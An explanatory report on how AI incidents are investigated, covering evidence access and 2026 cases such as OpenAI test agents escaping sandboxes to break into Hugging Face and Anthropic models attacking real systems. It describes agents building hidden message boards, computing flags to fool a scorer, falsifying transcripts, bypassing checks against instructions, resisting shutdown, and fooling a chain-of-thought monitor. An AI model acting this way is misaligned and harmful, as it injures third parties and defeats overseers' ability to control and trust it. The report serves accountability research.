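# Who holds the evidence after an AI catastrophe: developer secrecy, access rights and public verifiability

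## What evidence an AI catastrophe leaves and who holds it

An AI catastrophe is a sudden, large-scale harm in which an artificial intelligence system played a causal part. Investigators must establish what the system did, why, and which people and companies contributed. Investigators of air crashes and chemical fires have the same tasks, but they can usually examine the wreckage directly. Most of the evidence that would explain an AI system's conduct is stored on computers belonging to the company that built it (the developer) or the company that put it to work (the deployer), and much of that evidence is commercially secret, private or dangerous to release. Disputes over these investigations are therefore largely about who may examine the evidence, on whose terms, and whether anyone else can check the findings.

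The problem is most severe with AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses which tools to use, such as a database query or a command to a machine, and acts on the results. A single task can run to thousands of steps with no person watching.

### A blackout with three explanations

In an invented case, a regional power company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance on its grid. The model belongs to an outside developer and runs on the developer's servers, but the power company's engineers wrote the agent's instructions and connected it to the switching software. One winter evening, the agent opens breakers at three substations within a few minutes. The remaining lines overload, protective equipment trips, and two million people lose power until the next day. Several die. The deaths alone would make this a "serious incident" under the European Union's AI Act. *Open Problems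 in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the Act's definition of that term with competing definitions.

The agent may have pursued an aim nobody had given it, for example after working out that an outage would delay the software change that was due to replace it. It may have followed a bad instruction, either because a planner typed the wrong list of substations or because an attacker hid a command in a maintenance ticket that the agent read, which is known as prompt injection. Or the engineers may have misconfigured it by connecting it to the live grid instead of a simulator.

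Both the response and the blame depend on which explanation is true. If the agent had an aim of its own, every other customer of the same model may be in danger. If an attacker planted the command, investigators need to identify the attacker and the vulnerability needs to be fixed. If the cause was a misconfiguration, the problem may be confined to one control room. The developer benefits from a finding that the engineers made the error, the power company benefits from a finding that the model did, and each holds evidence that the other lacks. More than one explanation can also be true, since a planted command does little harm through an agent that has no authority over breakers.

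After an AI catastrophe, there is reason to check early for misconfiguration. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 reported agent incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker in 62 of them. In those 62, the agents did what their task asked and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. These were small incidents that reached the news, so they are a weak guide to a catastrophe.

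### The evidence and its holders

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) list what an investigator might collect. The table below applies these lists to the blackout and adds the records of staff and victims.

| Evidence | Usual holder | What it can separate in the blackout |
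|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that make up a model) and checkpoints (copies from different stages of training) | Developer | Whoever has them can run the same model again and study its internals. They help to tell a fault in the model from a fault in its instructions or wiring. |
| Training data and training records | Developer | Whether training taught or rewarded such conduct. Strong on an aim of the agent's own, silent on misconfiguration. |
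| Transcript (the record of one run, with inputs, actions and results) and chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers) | Developer; the power company has part of it, often without the reasoning | Whether an instruction to open the breakers existed, where it came from, and what the model wrote about it. The best single source for telling an aim of its own from a bad instruction. |
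| Tool-call and server logs | Power company for the commands to the grid; developer or cloud host for the calls to the model | Which system each command reached and with what permissions. The best source on misconfiguration. |
| Internal evaluations (tests of ability or conduct that the developer runs and need not publish) | Developer | Whether the model had done similar things before, and whether the developer knew. |
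| Staff messages, approvals and risk registers | Each company holds its own | Who gave the agent its permissions and what they meant it to do. Separates a deliberate but bad instruction from a slip in the set-up. |
| Victims' logs | Neighbouring grid operators, hospitals, other customers | What happened and when. They rarely favour one explanation, but they can contradict either company's timeline. |

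Splitting the evidence between holders causes as much trouble as any gap in the list. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what each side sees when a deployer reaches a model through the developer's interface. The developer's logs contain the text that went into the model and the text that came out, tied to a customer account. They do not show the agent's tools, the machines it ran on or the effects of its commands. A victim sees the effects but has nothing that identifies the model or the account. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attributed only when the victim's inquiry connected with OpenAI's. In the blackout, the developer can see that the model asked for three breakers to open but cannot tell whether the breakers were real. The power company knows they were real but may never have seen any of the model's reasoning.

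*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) also distinguishes two layers of logs. An agent's trajectory log records the task, the plan and the requests, while a separate layer records the function calls that the program's code executed. In the paper's example, a research assistant produced a false synthesis for one task, and the analyst had to trace a variable through several pieces of code to learn that one step had read from a knowledge base. The power company's agent might have written "open breaker 14 in the simulator" while the code sent the command to a substation. Investigators with only the transcript would know that the agent was trying to run a test but not where the command went, and the test would look like sabotage if they had only the substation's log.

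Sidhu and colleagues want investigators to have records of design changes made after deployment, safeguards, and how staff approved or escalated decisions. These records can help explain why anyone let an agent operate breakers without a second signature, which model logs don't show.

### What an investigator of an agent needs

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation accident analysis, which treats a crash as the end of a chain of causes, and divide their own chain into three parts. System factors come from development: training data, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every use) and the scaffolding (code that passes material between the model, the user and the tools). Contextual factors are specific to a deployment, such as an unclear task, a tool with excessive permissions or a web page with a hidden command. Cognitive errors are closest to the harm,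 and occur when the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, decides badly or carries out a decision wrongly. By "cognitive errors" they mean observable flaws in the agent's behavior, without claiming that it has a human-like mind.

To trace the chain, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Activity logs should cover every input and output of the model and of each scaffolding component, with timestamps and identifiers, because a filter that silently dropped a warning before it reached the model can matter as much as the model itself. System documentation should give the exact version, a log of changes and the settings that govern randomness, so that someone can run the incident again. For severe cases, the paper also recommends access to the model itself, through a secure programme at the developer if necessary. Tool information should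 record what the agent could do with each tool, how it got access, the tool's state before and after, and which errors came back. The model's reasoning and actions are evidence about all three kinds of cause. User prompts and tool records are mainly evidence about context, and change logs about the system.

The paper separates what an incident report should contain by default (the exact version, public documentation, logs with personal data removed) from what developers should keep and hand over on request, which is nearly everything else. Developers don't necessarily keep this material. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. That year, both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. If the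 power company had signed one of these agreements, the developer's half of the transcript might not exist.

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant shows what evidence public advisories can leave out. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could identify the likely factors, but they could not say whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request or had recognised it and obeyed anyway. Only the reasoning traces and logs would show which failure occurred, and the two failures need different repairs.

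### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that an investigation depends first on what the investigator can access and second on the type of AI system. White-box access means the investigator has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model. Grey-box access covers the deployment's logs, prompts, tool-call records and configuration, but not the model's internals. Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs and whatever else is visible from outside.

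The paper's running example is a financial advice firm that deploys another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate. The model's provider, which has white-box access, traces the steering with high confidence to poisoned examples in the data used for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The firm, which has grey-box access, shows that a suspicious entry in the assistant's document store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the transaction checks ran as configured. This supports a finding of medium confidence. An outside regulator builds a surrogate, an imitation of the model, and uses it to show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. But the regulator cannot tell whether the cause lay in the model or in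 what the model received, so it has low confidence in its conclusion.

The paper stipulates these grades rather than measuring them, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their workflow as a framework that has not yet been tested on real investigations. They also warn that white-box methods, such as tracing behaviour to training examples, are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The levels are not strictly ordered because, as the paper notes, real access is often partial. For example, an investigator may hold the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompts. In the blackout, a developer with the weights but not the control-room logs could rule out very little about misconfiguration. The levels describe what an investigator holds, regardless of who the investigator is, so an energy regulator has only black-box access until someone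 gives it more, voluntarily or because a law compels them to.

Access shapes the work through four phases.

Collection means finding and acquiring the evidence, starting with whatever is likely to be lost soonest. Investigators with white-box access can take the weights and training records, and those with grey-box access can take the logs and configuration. Those with black-box access must ask the developer for anything beyond inputs and outputs, and there is no standard procedure for such requests.

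Preserving evidence means keeping it intact and being able to show that it is, using a chain of custody that records who held each item, when, and what they did to it. Model weights are easy to preserve because even a file that large has a short digital fingerprint, which changes if the file does and so can show whether it has been altered. Document stores, agent memories and configurations keep changing, so an investigator has to freeze a copy. In the financial example, the regulator saves transcripts and version names, then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

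Investigators test possible causes against one another, and these should always include the possibility that the model worked as built and caused harm without any attack. An investigator with the weights can compare the model with a known good copy or inspect its internal activity for a backdoor. One with grey-box access matches up logs and replays inputs on the parts of the system they can reach, while one with black-box access experiments on a surrogate model.

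Reporting gives the findings to people who can act on them, including courts, and investigators have to state how sure they are of each claim. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) stresses the difference between what investigators need for a reconstruction and what a report discloses, because a detailed report can leak confidential data. Providers may also never disclose their findings. The EU's AI Act obliges providers to investigate serious incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds no specific requirement for providers of AI systems to report the result.

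Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the pattern across these phases an inversion. The weights and training history are the most durable evidence and often the most revealing, but they usually stay with the developer, and the people the incident hurt first cannot access them.

### Why a record of actions does not settle intent

Suppose investigators obtain every command the agent sent on the night of the blackout, so they know which breakers it opened, in what order and with whose credentials. Those commands fit all three explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating AI models' motives, draws the relevant distinction between misalignment, where the system knew that its harmful act violated the user's intent and went ahead, and a mistake, where it caused harm without realising it. The post uses "motivation" to mean only a simple factor that helps explain a model's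 behaviour across many situations.

One collection describes ten cases in which alarming AI behaviour had a benign explanation. One case comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. Models had resisted being shut down in a test environment from Palisade Research, which looks like self-preservation. DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. When the team added to the prompt that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance vanished. The ten cases are presented to support an argument and are not a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how often the benign explanation is right. They do show that behaviour alone is poor evidence of motive.

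It would also help to have the model's reasoning, records of its conduct in similar situations, and re-runs of the same model with one thing changed. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, turns these into a procedure in which investigators read the chain of thought for hypotheses, then alter the environment and see whether each hypothesis predicts the result. Since no one has the true answer to compare with, the paper's standard of proof is agreement between independent experiments. One of the models studied, Kimi K2 Thinking, had to submit a small code change, but a check blocked it because of many older errors. In 13% of runs the model bypassed the check against instructions. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as one would expect if it was avoiding effort. The researchers then offered it a choice of reviews, one of which would miss the bypass. It did not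 pick that review more often after bypassing the check, so they found no substantial evidence that it knew it was defying the user, though a model that recognised the test might have behaved the same way.

Researchers have done this with a real incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether it really believed this. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue with simulated tools.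 In separate runs, they asked the model directly about an attack. After about four such edits, it said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When left to continue, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

A false belief about the maintainer does not explain that pattern well. The behaviour also recurred in tests across 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Anthropic's later Opus 5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model probably engages in "motivated reasoning", interpreting the evidence in whatever way lets it complete the task. This falls between the explanations in the blackout, because the institute had given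 the model its goal but the model chose forbidden means. A grid agent that cut off a region to finish its maintenance list on time would be a similar case, and "an aim nobody gave it" would describe it only loosely.

The institute got this far because it had the full chain of thought, could re-run the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, and had agreed terms with Anthropic for sharing unredacted transcripts. It lacked information about training, so its account of where the tendency came from is indirect. Any investigation of the blackout would face two further problems. The reasoning text comes from the system under suspicion, and there is no settled way to verify it. Re-runs are useful only to the extent that the model fails to notice them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated runs that its tool results were fabricated, and the team left it out of the incident replay. Anthropic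 acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that choosing transcripts in which a model never mentions being tested falls far short of ruling out subtler awareness.

Re-running an incident also takes preparation. At a minimum, someone must have saved the transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was working with, and a live service such as a power grid will not return to the state it was in at the time. Outsiders without any of this can still test whether a misconfiguration could have caused the harm. Wang and colleagues rebuild reported incidents offline, together with a control copy that lacks only the suspected cause. They rebuilt a 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Current models wiped the data in about half the runs when the tests shared that database and in none of 15 runs when they did not. This shows that the reported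 cause is sufficient to produce the harm, but establishing whether it did so in the original incident requires the company's logs.

### Four views of who should examine the evidence

Some people would leave the inquiry to the developer, as a self-investigation, because its staff know the model and already hold most of the information that explains it. Others favour an invited investigation, in which outsiders work under an agreement with the developer. Three researchers did this over six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A third group would give regulators, legislatures and courts compulsory access, so that an inquiry's existence and scope do not depend on the developer's consent. The most demanding proposal is public verifiability, which means releasing enough evidence for people without special access to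 check a finding themselves.

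## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: what each party could see

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers after two days of preparation on other companies' machines. OpenAI had been running the agents in an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know who was responsible, whereas the power company in the invented blackout knew whose model it was using. OpenAI had the agents' reasoning but did not know that they had attacked anyone. Hugging Face and OpenAI did not compare what they had until a week after the attack.

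The test was based on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must find and exploit a weakness in software. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held in the target. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got out through Artifactory, a service OpenAI hosted to supply them with software packages.

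### An attacker without a name

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system had carried out from start to finish. Working from more than 17,000 recorded events, the company knew that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and taken several credentials, and it had found no tampering with the public models. The agents seemed to run on software built for security research, but Hugging Face could not tell which model drove them. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Both guesses were wrong, because the developer itself had reduced the model's safeguards.

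Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the evidence it held. It first gave the logs to commercial models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to another company.

Some of the best evidence came from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from it while fighting off the intrusion. The company's July 27 timeline matches those logs with its platform records and covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. The agents had encrypted many of their commands, and the company deciphered most of them.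 Without the server's logs, Hugging Face would presumably have known much less about the first two days, before the agents entered its systems.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data. According to the technical report OpenAI published on August 26, a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19 about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which agents in further test runs were attacking. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs.

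On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account at an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI did not report when Hugging Face first noticed that name, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face could have identified OpenAI sooner.

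OpenAI announced the connection on July 21, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report supports a narrower claim, that the team discovered an attack on OpenAI's own systems six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended, and confirmed the link between the two with Hugging Face's help.

### Additions and corrections

For several days the public knew little beyond who was responsible. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face published its timeline on July 27, and OpenAI added some details to its earlier post the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23 pages with OpenAI's short update. The update still contained facts missing from the 23 pages. OpenAI named Artifactory, which Hugging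 Face had described only as a package proxy, and disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts on four outside services.

Both companies revised their accounts. On July 29 Hugging Face edited its timeline to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal, the cloud company that hosted their outside base, but had got in through a program that one of Modal's customers had left unprotected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists further corrections. Hugging Face distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the roughly two and a half days the agents spent inside its systems. It also replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a statement that five customer datasets seemed to be connected to the test. Dubach sees dated corrections as part of a sound inquiry and silent changes as the real failure. Forlini described the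 Modal edit as quiet.

OpenAI mainly revised its account of which models were involved. On July 21 it attributed the attack to a combination of models "including" GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, and its president, Greg Brockman, reminded Fortune that OpenAI had not claimed those two were the full list. A week later OpenAI called the pre-release model "an internal-only prototype". According to the August report, two models took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a third, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, took part in the July 19 break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier said that Astra was not involved. That could be true, since OpenAI describes the third model as distinct from Astra, but readers of the earlier statement could not have known how closely the two were related.

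The largest addition came on August 5, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the video. The account now starts in May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory. In early July their traffic crashed the service. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI repaired it, believed it had fixed the problem and resumed training. Two days later the agents had built a new message board by a different method. Hugging Face could not have learned any of this from its own logs.

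### The warnings in OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI's August report covers events from the first signs in the spring to the response in July, as well as the causes in training and the planned repairs. It concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI was still separately reviewing how its staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing, the subject that raises the most awkward questions.

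The report shows that people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before the attack. On May 8 an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. By May 26 other agents had succeeded, and around then an internal team observed the message board and the forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated training run used credentials they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode was connected to the July attack.

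On June 27 a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After the July crash, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker and restarted the cyber tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although their own responders had noted it ten days earlier.

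OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the agents' reasoning revealed the danger while they were still preparing, but nobody was reading it. Outsiders cannot test the claim without access to the transcripts and the monitor.

According to the report, OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and help identify improvements. CrowdStrike was also one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI did not list the findings CrowdStrike checked or describe what it examined, so readers have little basis for judging how much its involvement supports the report.

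Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report left out the prompt the company gave the agents, any code, and the sample messages its staff had shown at Black Hat. The report quotes one short note from May, in which an agent asks others for a missing file, but its longer example of a message is hypothetical. Hugging Face's shorter report included lines of code and evidence from the company's own systems.

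The prompt is the most serious of these omissions. ExploitGym supplies standard templates that a company may use unchanged or adapt. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the prompt, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had told the agents to stay within bounds. OpenAI's own experiments suggest that instructions made a large difference. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. Because the instructions and software changed together, the result does not isolate the effect of the prompt, but it gives investigators an obvious reason to ask for it.

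Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents in the week of the report, and other states had asked it to preserve its files, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### Two sets of records

On the same day, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its report with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had set the scope and could redact non-public information, but the investigators read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The report was the first public account by outsiders of evidence that Hugging Face never had. The table compares what the two companies' records could establish.

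| Question | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | About 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13 | Internet access from July 8, and earlier episodes from the spring |
| What did the agents reach? | Hugging Face's servers, credentials, code and five customer datasets; the outside base | Accounts on other services and, on July 19, OpenAI's own systems |
| Which models? | Unknown | Mainly an internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, by METR's estimate |
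| How many agents? | No count; the July timeline refers to "the agent" | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| What were their instructions? | Inferred from what they looked for | The prompts, still unpublished |
| What was their reasoning? | Inferred from their actions | Chains of thought, and over 70,000 messages and files on the board |
| Had anyone been warned? | Nothing before its own alerts | Observations in May, an alert on June 27 and the July crash |

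Even with a good record of what was done in an attack, investigators can misjudge how many agents took part. The campaign looked to Hugging Face like the work of one persistent intruder moving between many short-lived machines. According to METR, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task. The 1,200 that found the message board began to divide up work, and one of them assigned jobs to others. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because a fix aimed at a single determined agent would not address hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries.

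OpenAI's records also helped to explain why the agents turned to the board, through two facts that do not appear in Hugging Face's logs. First, of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of the agents had probably received a task that nobody could complete. Second, OpenAI's review of past training runs found that models had sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles by forbidden means.

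The two sets can be checked against each other where they overlap. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 7,677 actions for July 11, more than for any other day, and METR found that traffic on the message board peaked on the same date. The timelines differ for July 9. Dubach, working from Hugging Face's timeline, puts the first command with full control of the outside server at 04:01. In OpenAI's table of events, the agents first ran code there at 08:30 and gained full control at 11:34. The discrepancy does not affect who was responsible, but resolving it would require both companies' logs.

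### From stealing answers to fooling the scorer

In July both companies gave the same motive for the attack. OpenAI said the models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat on the test. Six days later Hugging Face wrote that, as far as it could infer, the agents had wanted to steal the solutions. This was a reasonable reading of what the agents did, since the names and files of the datasets they opened suggested ExploitGym or a related benchmark. The logs were also good evidence that the agents did not want to destroy anything. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the Hugging Face report, told Fortune that the agents had made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result. But the companies' agreement only weakly confirms the motive, because OpenAI had already published its explanation and had contributed to Hugging Face's report.

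The METR investigators read the agents' reasoning and messages and concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Within about four hours of finding one another on the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could compute the correct flag for any task without solving it. They inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not found the flag in the intended way. They then spent most of their effort making fake successes look real, and some tried to falsify their own transcripts. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so the computed flags would have passed.

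Some agents did join for other reasons. Their chains of thought mention solutions to particular tasks, but also shared credentials and infrastructure, so the July account was more incomplete than false. OpenAI's August report repeats that account, describing the agents as cheating by "finding the solutions online" and likening the attack to stealing an answer. The report also acknowledges that models tried to hide from the evaluator how they had obtained a flag. OpenAI drew partly on METR's work, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it.

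METR's account is better supported on this point. Agents that could already compute every flag had little need to spend days breaking into another company for the answers, and METR quotes reasoning that fits the other purpose, studying the scorer. Its evidence has weaknesses, since the investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the many transcripts, and those models often made mistakes. Better protection of the answers would help against agents that want to steal them, but these agents already had the answers and were working on how to deceive the scorer. METR found that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Hugging Face could not have drawn either distinction from its own evidence, because the same downloads would have been equally useful for stealing answers and for studying the scorer.

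## The case for letting the developer investigate, and its record

The main argument for letting a developer investigate itself is that it already has the records when an incident comes to light and needs nobody's permission to read them. Hugging Face, by contrast, had to guess at the attackers' purpose because the agents' reasoning was on OpenAI's computers. Anthropic and OpenAI made this argument piecemeal between July and October 2026, in incident reports and to legislators, while both were disclosing break-ins by their own models.

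### What a developer can do first

Speed is the easiest advantage to document. After OpenAI's announcement of July 21, Anthropic decided to check its own hacking tests for similar break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the check on July 23, halted all cyber evaluations the same day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. Anthropic notified the victims and Irregular, the outside firm that had built the tests, on July 27, and published on July 30. It was then still discussing terms with METR for an independent review, and it announced a signed agreement only on September 9. Outsiders who had to wait for an agreement would have started after the developer had finished its first round of investigation.

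The amount of data is another obstacle for outsiders. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data on about 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few regulators could pay for that, and copying the data elsewhere would create security risks. These are reasons to run the search on the developer's machines, but an outsider could still choose the search terms.

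Developers can also do more with what they find. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the transcripts, altered the evidence in front of them and examined their internal activity, which requires the weights. The investigators can then make the repairs themselves. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that by August 31 Anthropic had deployed a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, and alerts a human.

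The evidence itself is also dangerous, because the transcripts contain victims' identities, stolen credentials and working attacks. Anthropic published one transcript, lightly redacted, and held back the others to protect the organisations concerned.

In some cases only the developer was in a position to start an inquiry. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of its first three victims and was still trying to contact the third. Its post says neither of the two had noticed anything, and press accounts match this. The post later makes the same claim about "the affected organizations" in general, which goes beyond what Anthropic had reported learning. It does not name the victims, so outsiders can't ask them. The security systems of PyPI, the public registry of Python software, did remove a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, but PyPI could not tell from this where the package came from.

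### Whether punishment would reduce disclosure

A company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts will find more embarrassing material than a competitor that searches none. If each discovery leads to lawsuits and fines, the cheapest policy is to stop searching. Anthropic hinted at this argument in July when it wrote that its approach was "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture". In software engineering, a blameless postmortem looks for the conditions behind an error without blaming the person who made it, so that people will speak freely. Anthropic also commended OpenAI for publishing and urged other developers to search their own records.

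The argument is stronger for employees than for companies. A blameless review protects an engineer from being fired, but why it should protect a company from the people its model harmed is much less obvious. Fear of punishment also discourages disclosure only if the company expects a hidden incident to stay hidden. A legislature could penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself, which would make investigating safer for the company than avoiding the evidence. At the Australian hearing on October 6, both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting. This is some evidence that they do not think a legal duty to disclose would prevent candour, though a duty to report an incident is different from a penalty for causing it.

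US policy relied heavily on self-policing. On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported that Trump said the firms would "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit noted that it has no legal force. But on October 9, administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

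### Anthropic's reviews, July to October

Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 test runs. Each incident it found began with a capture-the-flag exercise against a fictional target. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but misconfigured machines gave it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional one's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

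Anthropic judged this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped unprompted.

In a follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar, members of Congress criticised Anthropic for refusing to provide information they had requested. They noted that the earliest known incident, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. They also noted that Anthropic had started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although Anthropic's July post calls the review "proactive".

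The April date was wrong as well. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR. In the missed set it found a fourth incident, a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 that had gone undetected for about seven months. It disclosed this on September 9. Anthropic might have found the gap without the review, but it had already finished its first search and published the results.

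Anthropic's September report also withdrew the July label and instead attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment, recklessness and biased reasoning. The second resembles the "motivated reasoning" that the UK AI Security Institute found in a different Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Much of the new evidence came from Mythos 5. When the researchers altered the transcript to make it more apparent that the model was on the real internet, it acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the surrounding story, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

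Later information made other details from July less reassuring. The research model had stopped its attack, but in most re-runs it kept going, so its stopping may have been luck. The July post said that Opus 4.7 had obtained credentials and access to a database. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic deserves credit for these corrections, which made its product look worse and could not have been forced by any outsider at the time. They also show how much the public had to take on trust for six weeks. The first explanation persisted even after the correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*, which reported the September findings, still blamed the incidents on an environment that had accidentally misinformed the model, "and the model believed it".

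The wider search first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar or worse severity. This result is reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones, partly because Claude could have missed some. Anthropic found that a monitor reading chains of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's statements that everything was simulated, and a Claude model reading old transcripts could make the same mistake.

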